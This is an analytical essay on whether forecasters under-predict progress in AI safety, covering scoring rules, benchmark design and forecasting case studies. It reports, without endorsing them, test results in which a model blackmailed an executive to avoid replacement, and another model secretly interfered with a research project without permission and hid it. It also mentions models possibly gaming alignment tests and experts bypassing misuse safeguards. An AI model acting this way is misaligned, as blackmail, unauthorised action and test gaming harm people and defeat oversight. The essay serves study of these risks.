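# Forecasting defensive progress in AI safety: whether it is under-predicted, and where base rates can come from

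## What it means to under-predict defensive progress

Forecasts of the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) may do depend on how fast forecasters expect AI systems to gain dangerous abilities, and how fast they expect people to make those systems safer or find ways to protect themselves. Some writers suspect that forecasters under-predict defensive progress, meaning that they expect too little of this safety and protection. If these writers are right, many estimates of AI risk are too high. An estimate can also be too low if the forecaster counts on a safeguard that nobody builds or that arrives after the danger.

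To take an invented example, suppose there is a 20% chance that someone attempts an AI-assisted attack on a power grid in the next ten years, and that such an attempt would succeed half the time against today's defences. The risk of a successful attack is then 10%. If there is also a 60% chance that better defences arrive in time and cut the success rate to 10%, the risk falls to 20% × (0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10%), or 5.2%. Two forecasters who agree about the threat could therefore differ by a factor of five, with one ignoring the new defences and estimating 10%, and the other assuming they will arrive in time and estimating 2%.

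A dispute of this kind arose in 2025 over *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years and, in one ending, kills nearly everyone with engineered pathogens. Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected that the leading AI's powers grow enormously in the scenario while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted Buterin's essay with replies in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. He granted that a rival with a trustworthy AI could build countermeasures quickly enough, but he expected power to be too concentrated by then and feared that a trustworthy AI six months behind the leader would lose. In the same thread, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis. These arguments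 are about what is plausible. Determining whether forecasters *habitually* expect too little of defence requires a record of forecasts and a way to score them.

### What counts as defensive progress

Defensive progress is an advance that lowers the chance or the size of harm from a threat, in this field mainly a threat from AI systems. Capability progress is an advance in what AI systems can do, whether or not it makes them safer. Defensive progress comes from several quite different kinds of work:

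- Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. A change in training after which a coding model stops tampering with the tests that check its work would be an advance.
- Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model. In December 2025 the Transformer Circuits Thread, where the AI company Anthropic lists its work of this kind, announced "activation oracles", language models trained to answer plain-language questions about their own activations (the internal numbers that a model computes as it works).
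- Misuse safeguards stop people from getting dangerous help out of a model. One example is a filter that recognises a request for nerve-agent instructions even when the user has dressed it up as chemistry homework.
- Cyber defence protects software and networks. Buterin expects developers to run AI bug-finders on their code before they release it, so that attackers find little left to exploit.
- Biodefence protects people from pathogens. Buterin's rough guess is that better indoor air would cut the spread of airborne disease fourfold, that telling infected people at once would cut it threefold, and that a mild boost to the immune system would add a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together these give an 18-fold reduction, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading.

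Biodefence is also one of the four kinds of protective technology that Buterin wants to speed up (Wiblin and Harris, 2024, *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*). Another is sturdier physical infrastructure, such as the satellite internet service Starlink.

Because the definition is about harm, an activation oracle doesn't count as defensive progress until someone uses it to catch a misbehaving model. The bug-finder is hard to classify because it is also capability progress. Buterin concedes that in the short term, if an attacker were the only one with a superintelligent bug-finder, they would find plenty of bugs.

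### How to state a forecast and score it

For a yes-or-no question, a forecast is a single probability. For a quantity, it is a distribution, which assigns a probability to each range of possible values. For example, a forecaster predicting what share of disguised requests will get past next year's filters might give a one in ten chance that it is below 2%, an even chance that it is below 8%, and a nine in ten chance that it is below 25%. The median forecast is then 8%.

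A forecaster is well calibrated when events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so about one in five of the events given a 20% chance should occur. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two models of the ten-year risk of heart disease that were about equally good at telling higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones, but one of them overstated the risk across the board. At the traditional intervention threshold of 20%, that model would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and the well-calibrated one 110.

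Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. Someone who says "30%" every morning in a town where it rains on 30% of days is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. The usual measure of overall accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average of (*p* − *x*)² over all the questions, where *p* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

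Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to announce something other than what they believed. Statisticians now call such a score proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as proper if a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating the distribution she believes, and strictly proper if no other statement does as well. The Brier score is strictly proper. If she believes the probability is *p* but announces *q*, her expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), where lower is better. She can't control the last term, and the first is zero only when *q* equals *p*. If the rule used the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of its square, someone who believed 70% would do best by announcing 100%.

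Published Brier scores use two scales. Brier's original version adds the squared error for "rain" to the squared error for "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2. The other version counts only one of these errors, so it runs from 0 to 1 and its scores are half as large. The Good Judgment Project, which won a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament of 2011 to 2015, was scored on the 0-to-2 scale. A forecaster who said 80% each time and was right 80% of the time would have scored 0.32 there, a roughly middling score according to Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. The same performance scores 0.16 on the 0-to-1 scale.

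Scores also depend on how hard the questions are, so they are comparable only between forecasters who faced similar questions. On ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with people, superforecasters (generalists with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments) scored 0.081 and the best AI model then in the sample scored 0.101, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

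A forecaster with no skill should forecast the base rate, and a skilled one should start from it. The base rate is how often an outcome has occurred among comparable past cases, which are called the reference class. If 12 of 40 earlier security projects delivered a working product by their stated date, the base rate for the next such project is 30%. Brier's paper gives an example of ten occasions with actual rain forecasts, and rain fell on three of them. Forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42 on his scale, where lower is better, and forecasting 20% would have scored 0.44. The actual forecasts, which varied from one occasion to the next, scored 0.19.

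The Good Judgment Project found something similar when it asked trained forecasters which of its principles they had used. Only the use of comparison classes had a significant positive correlation with success. Most of the forecasting questions were about geopolitics and resolved within a year, though, so nobody knows how widely the finding applies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) likewise notes that a forecaster can be well calibrated on short, precise questions and badly calibrated on long-range, vague ones. For defensive research, it is also hard to decide which past cases are comparable at all.

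### Under-prediction as a signed error

The Brier score cannot show under-prediction, because squaring an error removes its direction. The right measure is the signed error, which is the outcome minus the forecast, scaled so that a positive number means more progress than forecast. For a batch of yes-or-no questions, each asking whether some advance will happen, the signed error is the share that came true minus the average forecast probability. Van Calster and colleagues call this comparison "mean calibration".

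When a forecast is of a quantity, the sign of the error depends on whether a higher or lower value counts as progress. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) collected forecasts from 169 experts and superforecasters in 2022, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how the early questions turned out. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the actual cost was $7.50. Subtracting the forecast from the actual cost gives +$3.00, but the goal is cheaper hydrogen, so the signed error is negative to show that there was less progress than forecast.

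Forecasters under-predict defensive progress when it repeatedly exceeds their forecasts. One surprise does not show under-prediction, because events that a forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen one time in ten.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to each of 20 possible defensive advances, and nine happen. That is 45%, so the signed error is +15 percentage points. If the forecasts were right and the outcomes were independent, the share that happened would vary around 30% with a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 20), or about 10 points. The observed error is about 1.5 times that, and nine or more advances would happen about 11% of the time by chance, so the result only suggests under-prediction.

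Independence is also a generous assumption, because one breakthrough or new law can settle several questions at once. If the outcomes of every pair of questions had a correlation of just 0.1, the standard error would grow to about 17 points and the +15 would be unremarkable.

The standard error shrinks slowly as questions are added. A 15-point error reaches two standard errors at 38 independent questions, which is also the number that had resolved in the whole XPT, across all its subjects. A 5-point error needs more than 300. For a precise curve of stated against observed probabilities, Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases in which the event happened and 200 in which it did not.

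A good Brier score does not show that forecasts are unbiased. In the same invented example, the constant forecast of 30% scores 0.27 with nine successes in 20. With only three successes, the signed error is −15 points, just as large in the other direction, but the score is 0.15, which looks much better because rare events are easier to score well on.

### The absolute claim and the relative claim

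The claim that forecasters under-predict defensive progress can be absolute or relative. The absolute claim is that defence progresses more than forecast, so its signed error (outcome minus forecast) is positive. The relative claim is that the signed error is larger for defence than for capability. Either claim can be true when the other is false, and the relative claim is the one that matters for most questions about AI risk.

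A simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith helps show why. In it, each AI developer has a capability frontier (the most powerful systems it has built or deployed so far) and a safety range (the most powerful systems it could build or deploy safely). The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Suppose both are measured on one invented scale of AI power, and forecasters expect the safety range to reach 150 by some date and the frontier to reach 140, leaving a margin of 10.

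| Invented case | Safety range | Capability frontier | Margin | Absolute claim | Relative claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 150 | 140 | +10 | false | false |
| Fast progress | 160 (error +10) | 170 (error +30) | −10 | true | false |
| Slow progress | 145 (error −5) | 120 (error −20) | +25 | false | true |

In the fast case, defence does better than anyone expected, but the developer still ends up with systems it cannot run safely. In the slow case, defence does worse than expected, but the margin more than doubles. The change in the margin always equals the signed error for defence minus the signed error for capability, and the relative claim is about that difference.

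The model can subtract one quantity from the other because both are on the same scale. This is less straightforward with real data, since a +15-point error on questions about filters and a +15-point error on questions about mathematics benchmarks have no common unit. Carlsmith also lists simplifications of his own, such as ignoring that capability has many dimensions and that one developer's caution does not bind the others.

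For some threats, the absolute claim is enough. Measles does not become more dangerous as AI improves, so if clean indoor air spreads faster than forecast, the risk from measles is lower than forecast. An AI model whose weights are already public is closer to this case than a future model is, though users can still find better ways to exploit it. A pathogen that an AI designs to get around the air filters requires the relative claim.

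The distinction also limits what general optimism about human responses can show. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, Stefan Schubert argues that predictions often underrate how far people will act to avert a disaster they can see coming. That is a reason to expect the absolute claim to hold, but it is little help in judging whether capability will beat its own forecasts by even more. Capability has beaten its forecasts by a wide margin on several measures. On four AI benchmarks in the XPT, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems went on to achieve, and domain experts 24.6%. Capability can also fall short of forecasts. Respondents to a survey on AI progress in 2025 expected a score of 88% on one benchmark by the end of that year, and the actual figure was 81%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading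 AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. But if errors like those in the XPT are typical, defence could beat its forecasts by a wide margin and still lose ground to capability.

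## Writing forecast questions that measure defence

Testing the relative claim, that defence exceeds its forecasts by more than capability does, requires questions that measure only defence. Suppose a safety score rises whenever models become more capable. If forecasters expect it to reach 60 by the end of next year and it reaches 75, the signed error of +15 reflects a surprise about capability. Counting that error for defence would make the relative claim look better supported than it is.

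### What to measure

A defensive advance usually goes through several stages. Researchers publish a result, models score better on a test, companies build the method into systems that people use, and the method prevents some harm. A question can be about any of these stages, and forecasts can be too low at one stage and too high at another. This has happened with forecasts of AI capabilities. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed 69 resolved questions from a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus and found no bias overall. But forecasters had expected too little progress on benchmarks, and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Prieto doubted that some of these measures had much to do with AI, since one of them tracked supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations.

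Questions about research results are the easiest to resolve, because someone only has to check whether a paper exists. But a method can work in a paper and fail on the models that matter. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes tests of "deception probes", which check a model's internal activity for signs that it is deliberately doing badly on a test. The probes worked well on small models at every level of difficulty, but were less accurate on a larger model doing a more complex task with outside tools. Someone who had forecast "researchers will build a working detector by 2025" could claim to have been right, although nobody could yet rely on one.

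A test score shows how well a method works on that test, but not whether anyone uses the method, and it may not measure protection at all.

Adoption matters because companies do not always use the best defence available. In the institute's latest tests, basic and widely available attacks defeated some recent systems, while others withstood specialists for many hours. The difference usually depended on how much effort the developer had put in. Question writers therefore have to specify which systems count, since a defence could be present in the best-defended model but missing from some of the ten most-used models. They also have to define adoption, because a developer may guard heavily against biological misuse and much less against everything else. Even with these details settled, a question about adoption measures how widely a safeguard is used, not whether it works.

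People ultimately care about harm avoided, but nobody can observe a disaster that did not happen. The amount of harm that does occur is a poor substitute for measuring defence, because it can be low for other reasons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concluded that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning harm from the company's models pursuing aims it did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this conclusion for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that it was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher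 risk.

Forecast questions about defence should ask separately what a model could do if nobody stopped it and how often the safeguards would stop it, because a low risk can come from either a weak model or strong safeguards. Suppose model A would succeed in 1% of its sabotage attempts, with no monitoring. Model B would succeed in half of its attempts, but monitoring stops 98% of those that would otherwise work, so it also succeeds 1% of the time. If the next version of A is as capable as B and still unmonitored, its success rate rises to 50%, whereas B's monitoring already works against a model that capable. Anthropic's report makes a similar separation, arguing separately that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities and that safeguards would probably prevent harm.

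### Fixed tests and adaptive tests

A fixed test gives every model the same questions or attacks. Scores on it can rise while protection stays the same, because the models may have become more capable in general, their developers may have trained them against the known attacks, or the models may recognise the test and behave well only during it. In adaptive testing, the attackers know the defence and adjust to it, as real attackers would.

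Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely safety scores follow general capability. The title means passing off gains in capability as gains in safety. They took the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used principal component analysis to combine each model's scores into the single weighted sum on which the models differed most. This "capabilities score" captured about 71% of the variation between the models.

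They next ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the two orders are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treated any correlation below 40% as low.

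| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising stronger AI) | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| ANLI | Copes with sentences chosen to fool older models | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers that people prefer | 79% |
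| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 78% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 33% |
| Three sets of jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get round its refusals | −28% to −43% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −81% to −88% |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks in the study correlated with capability. Most of the benchmarks with low correlations measured bias or resistance to jailbreaks, and more capable models did worse on sycophancy and dangerous knowledge. The difference between fixed and adaptive attacks was especially clear. ANLI is a fixed set of examples chosen because they defeated the best models at the time, and later models did better on it simply by becoming more capable. Resistance to adaptive attacks, which search for a model's weak points, showed no such improvement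 in either language models or image classifiers.

A benchmark can still measure safety if its scores correlate highly with capability. A model that misunderstands its instructions less often will cause fewer accidents, and that is defensive progress. Developers with the most capable models may also spend the most on safety, which would produce a correlation even if capability did nothing to help. But if a score mostly follows capability, forecasting it adds little to a forecast of capability, and a score that beats its forecast is no evidence for the relative claim. Ren and colleagues point out that a useless benchmark could also have a low correlation with capability, so a low correlation is not enough to show that a benchmark is good.

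Their most surprising example is the Brier score, which researchers sometimes use to check whether AI models' confidence in their answers is justified. When Ren and colleagues compared language models on it, the ranking had a 95.5% correlation with plain accuracy. This is because the score depends on accuracy as well as calibration. For a model that states a confidence of *c* and is right a share *a* of the time, the expected score is the calibration error, (*a* − *c*)², plus *a*(1 − *a*), which shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. A model that is right 95% of the time and always states 85% confidence gets 0.01 + 0.0475, or about 0.06. One that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% is perfectly calibrated but gets 0.24, which is much worse. The calibration error alone had a correlation of only 20.1% with accuracy, so a question about whether models' confidence is justified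 should use that.

The models in the study are long out of date, and Ren and colleagues advised researchers to recheck the correlations as training methods changed. The AI Security Institute later made a similar comparison using attacks from a public competition, and found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted them. It measured capability with GPQA, whose creators had presented it partly as a tool for safety research.

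Evidence also suggests that models can improve on a known test without becoming safe in general. In 2025, researchers tested 16 models in fictional companies, giving them access to emails that revealed a threat to replace them or a conflict with their goals. In one set-up, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs. By May 2026, several later Claude models had scored zero on the original test, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026). Anthropic warned that the models' prior knowledge of the test might have affected their scores. A follow-up study that summer used new scenarios, and in one of them Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with a research project without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11. This shows that a question such as "will blackmail on this test fall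 below 1%?" would have revealed little about other kinds of misbehaviour. It does not show that Claude's improvement was limited to the original test, because Gemini is a different company's model.

Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic also acknowledges models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks.

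The time experts need to defeat a safeguard is harder to inflate, because the experts can adapt when the defence changes. The AI Security Institute tested the safeguards against biological misuse in two leading AI systems released six months apart. Its experts took 10 minutes to find a method that bypassed the first system's safeguards across many harmful requests. They took more than seven hours to find one for the second system, about 40 times as long.

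This measure also has no maximum, unlike a percentage score. Since it can grow many times over, it makes sense to count the signed error in doublings. If a forecaster expected two hours and the answer was seven, the outcome would be 3.5 times the forecast, an error of +1.8 doublings.

Still, a comparison of two systems is not enough to establish a trend. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the comparison as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations", which a reader could easily take to apply to the whole industry. The institute wrote that progress can look rapid or very muted depending on which systems and kinds of misuse are measured, and its experts got past the safeguards of every system they tested. A forecast question should therefore specify the kind of misuse and the rule for choosing systems.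 It should also specify the testers' level of skill, because a change of staff could otherwise be mistaken for a change in safety.

### Gross or net of offence

Testers' tools improve as well. If experts need seven hours to defeat this year's safeguard and would need 14 to defeat next year's with the same tools, an AI assistant that halves their time next year will make the measure show no progress. That is the right result for a net measure, which lets attackers improve and shows how safe people are, but not for a gross measure, which holds attackers fixed to show how much the defence has improved.

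In cybersecurity, the same AI model can help both attackers and defenders. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and, through Project Glasswing, gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Mythos* that a public release would have given attackers many previously unknown flaws in essentially all the world's software. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had had models of this class since February but had delayed general release until June, when it had stronger safeguards. According to his account, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, many companies used the delay to secure their systems.

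A new model may help attackers more than defenders if it is much better than earlier models at exploiting flaws but only a little better at finding them. Attackers need a working exploit, while defenders mainly need to know that a flaw exists. A working exploit does help defenders see which repairs are urgent.

To see how the choice of measure changes the result, take an invented network with 1,000 flaws, of which attackers can exploit 5%.

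| Stage | Flaws left | Share attackers can exploit | Exploitable flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new model | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| Only defenders have it, and they repair 400 flaws | 600 | 5% | 30 |
| Attackers get a similar model | 600 | 20% | 120 |
| Attackers get it and nobody has made repairs | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |

The 400 repairs count as a success at every stage on a gross measure, but on a net measure the network becomes safer and then more dangerous than it was at the start. The repairs still lowered the risk, because without them there would have been 200 exploitable flaws instead of 120. A forecaster should compare 120 with 50 to judge how dangerous the world will be, and with 200 to judge whether the programme helped. The second comparison needs an estimate, because nobody can count the flaws that would have existed without the repairs.

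The closing date matters as much as the measure. A question that closed during the defenders' head start would resolve at 30, while one that closed six months later might resolve at 120. Access can also be partial. Claude Fable 5, the model of the same class that Anthropic released to the public in June, passed some requests to a weaker model, so the attackers' share may rise more slowly than in the example.

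### Who resolves the question, and by what date

Many defensive advances have no official statistic, so someone has to judge the outcome. One solution is to ask forecasters what a group of experts will later say. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in 2025 with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has over 300 experts. It described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panellists would then choose each one as the best match. On average, respondents predicted that 23% of panellists would choose the rapid scenario, but the institute first reported this as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen.

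Critics objected that a scenario can be the best match without coming true, and that a share of votes is not a probability. Someone who is certain that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario should answer 30%, even if they are certain that most of the panel will choose another one. Someone else might see a 51% chance of progress so rapid that every panellist would choose "rapid", and a 49% chance of almost no progress. The average "rapid" vote they expect is 51%, but the most likely result is 100%, and it was unclear from the question which number to give.

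A study author replied that resolving the question this way made it possible to reward accurate forecasts. The institute nevertheless changed its report by early December 2025, and it now presents the 23% as the share of panellists the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. A question that avoids the problem is "What is the probability that more than half of the panel will choose the rapid scenario?"

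If a single organisation resolves the question, its independence and access matter. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. But if a forecast question depends on such a review, a developer could prevent the question from resolving by blocking an unfavourable review. The question should state what happens if a review is blocked.

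A forecast question should also state whether the deadline applies to the event or to its publication. The AI Security Institute's December 2025 report covers models released up to October, so it could not settle a question about the best safeguards at the end of that year. Short periods can also make counts of papers misleading. Prieto suspected that the number of papers over six months depended more on the timing of conferences than on the growth of the field.

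### Rewriting "alignment will be solved by 2030"

This prediction leaves all of these choices open. "Solved" could mean that a method exists or that every company uses it, nobody in particular gets to decide, and "by 2030" may or may not include 2030 itself. Three narrower questions could replace it:

1. In adaptive tests that an outside body publishes during 2029, will experts need more than 100 hours to find a new scenario in which the most capable public model secretly acts against its instructions in at least 10% of runs?
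2. On 31 December 2029, will at least four of the five developers that lead a named capability index be using only models that have met this standard, including models that only their own staff can use?
3. By 31 December 2029, will an outside reviewer, with full access and the right to publish without the developer's consent, conclude that the most capable model would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe even if it had the ability and nobody was monitoring it?

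The first question is about an adaptive test score and the second is about adoption. The third separates alignment from limited capability and monitoring, either of which could keep the risk low even if the model's aims were bad. The answers could easily differ. If the first were "yes" and the second "no", at least one developer could build a model that met the standard, but too many of its rivals had not.

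The first question also needs a rule about chance results. A model that misbehaves in 3% of runs will misbehave at least twice in 20 runs about 12% of the time, and so appear to reach the 10% line. Experts who tried ten such scenarios would have a 72% chance of at least one false alarm. The rule could be that a failure counts only if it reappears at the same rate in 200 fresh runs.

Finally, if nobody carries out the tests, the first two questions should be void, because resolving them "no" would count a lack of testing as a lack of progress. Whether anyone will carry out the tests should be a separate question.

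## What forecasters expected of AI safety and what happened

Forecasting contests rarely include questions about defence. In a survey on AI progress in 2025, 421 people forecast scores on five capability benchmarks, changes in four of OpenAI's official risk levels, AI companies' revenue and public concern about technology. Epoch AI, a research group that helped analyse the answers, found that the forecasters' record was mixed. None of the questions covered how well any safeguard would work. The direct evidence on defence comes from a handful of cases: a contest from 2021, two public targets set by AI companies, a batch of AI-written proofs about software, and two studies of biological risk. Only the contest includes a numerical forecast of defence that can be compared with a result.

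### The Hypermind contest

In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, set up a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would have reached on each of four tests by 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Three tests measured capability, and the fourth, adversarial CIFAR-10, measured a defence.

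CIFAR-10 is a collection of photographs, each 32 pixels square and showing one of ten kinds of thing, such as a frog or a ship. In the adversarial version, an attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. A person barely notices the change, but an undefended model that labels almost every original correctly can get almost every altered picture wrong. A model's robust accuracy is the share of photographs it labels correctly under attack. The attack searches for weak points in each model separately, and general capability barely raises the score, as Ren and colleagues found for image classifiers. Adversarial CIFAR-10 therefore measures defence more cleanly than most safety benchmarks do.

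| Test | Subject | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 points |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 points |
| Something Something v2 | Actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 points |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Altered photographs | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 points |

Progress exceeded the forecasts on all three capability tests and fell short of the forecast on the only defence test. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that capabilities were advancing quickly and safety slowly. The results are evidence against both the absolute claim (that defensive progress exceeds forecasts) and the relative claim (that it exceeds them by more than capability progress does).

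However, the contrast depends heavily on the closing date. Google published Minerva, the model that raised the MATH record from about 7% to 50.3%, on the day the forecasts closed. If they had closed one day earlier, the signed error on MATH would have been about −6 points, a bigger shortfall than the one on robustness.

The error on MMLU is harder to attribute to luck. Forecasters expected the best score to rise about 7 points from the 49.8% at the start of the contest, but it rose nearly 18, which was outside their 90% confidence interval. A year later, the MMLU result was again far outside the Hypermind forecast, although the MATH result was within it. In his *Personal forecasting retrospective*, Eli Lifland, who placed 70th of 146 forecasters in the 2022 round, blamed two mistakes. He had underestimated how many easy improvements researchers would find once GPT-3 had drawn attention to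 language models, and he had given too little weight to how fast scores usually rise on a new language benchmark. The second mistake may also partly explain why the errors differed from those on defence, since MATH and MMLU were new, while researchers had been working on adversarial CIFAR-10 for years.

Some of the error may also be specific to Hypermind's forecasters. Their prizes averaged about $80 per person for each benchmark, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a forecast could be. Steinhardt ranked their forecasts for 2023 and 2024 last among the several groups he compared, behind both groups in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. But better-paid forecasters also underestimated the jump in mathematics. Steinhardt had hired Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, to forecast the MATH score for 2026, and 50.3% was around the 75th percentile of that forecast.

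The error on robustness was much smaller, and the result was within the range forecasters had considered plausible. Researchers at DeepMind had set the 66.6% record in March 2021, before the contest opened. Forecasters expected a gain of almost four points, but the record did not improve.

Steinhardt's review of the 2023 forecasts covered only MATH and MMLU, but later robustness results can be compared with the original forecast for 2022. *Initial Query*, a test prompt for AI models on security researcher Nicholas Carlini's website, includes a copy of the main leaderboard, which lists one model from early 2023 at 70.69% and another from later that year at 71.07%. Models therefore reached the level forecast for June 2022 roughly eight months late. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) raised the record to about 74% in April 2024. *VanillaBench*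 (2026) gives 75.28% as the best figure in July 2026, so the record in June 2025 must have been between about 74% and 75.28%.

These results also show why one benchmark proves little. A single paper can raise the record by four points after a year without change, so whether a forecast turns out too high or too low depends on when the question closes. The realistic maximum score is also below 100%. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, a small study with human judges suggested that the original label no longer fits about 10% of the attacked pictures. A model that labeled such a picture by what it now looks like would be marked wrong. The same paper estimates that reaching human performance with the best current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips. A forecaster who extended the trend of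 2023 and 2024 in a straight line would therefore expect too much progress.

Making models robust also lowers their accuracy on unaltered images. According to *VanillaBench*, the ten most robust models label about 94% of unaltered photographs correctly, about six percentage points less than ordinary models. A company that expects few attacks may therefore prefer an ordinary model.

The test also covers only a narrow threat, since real attackers need not limit themselves to faint changes in colour. Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* describes a contest in which attackers could submit any picture they liked. They won if the model confidently called something a bird when every human judge called it a bicycle. In Metaculus' *When will image recognition be made robust against unrestricted adversaries?* (2019), 78 people forecast when a defence would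 withstand such attacks. Their combined forecast gave a 25% chance by August 2024 and a 50% chance by September 2026. The question was still open in November 2025. Under the forecast, that was slightly more likely than not, so it doesn't show that the predicted dates were too early or too late.

### Targets set by AI companies

AI companies sometimes announce a date by which they hope to solve a safety problem. A company can sensibly aim for something it will probably miss, so these targets are hard to grade as forecasts. If a team privately gave its goal a 20% chance and failed, the signed error is −20 points, compared with −80 points if it gave the goal an 80% chance. Companies rarely publish the probability, so a missed target shows the direction of the error but little about its size. Targets also tend to be optimistic, because they help to recruit staff and win resources.

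OpenAI set the most ambitious target in July 2023, when it announced a team for "superalignment", the alignment of AI systems much more capable than people. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years, using a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had already secured. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, planned first to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a human researcher, then to run it on a very large scale to do much of the remaining work. OpenAI acknowledged that success was not guaranteed.

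OpenAI's four-year deadline is July 2027, so it has not formally missed the target. But Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team ten months after announcing it. Leike wrote that his group had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. The state of the field also makes success by July 2027 very unlikely. METR attributed the low risk from Anthropic's models mainly to their limited capabilities, and a superintelligent system would not have those limits. The intermediate goal may come closer to being met, since AI systems now do a growing share of research.

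The likely miss has as much to do with institutions as with science. In 2023, someone estimating the chance of success had to consider both whether the problem could be solved in four years and whether OpenAI would keep paying people to work on it. Suppose they gave the team a 60% chance of surviving with its promised resources, and gave the research a 30% chance of success if it did and a 5% chance if it did not. The overall chance would be 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5%, or 20%, compared with 30% if they had assumed the team would survive.

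In his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He came much closer to a forecast when he wrote that he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a dependable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. The goal was several years more ambitious than this prediction, so missing the goal would not make the prediction wrong.

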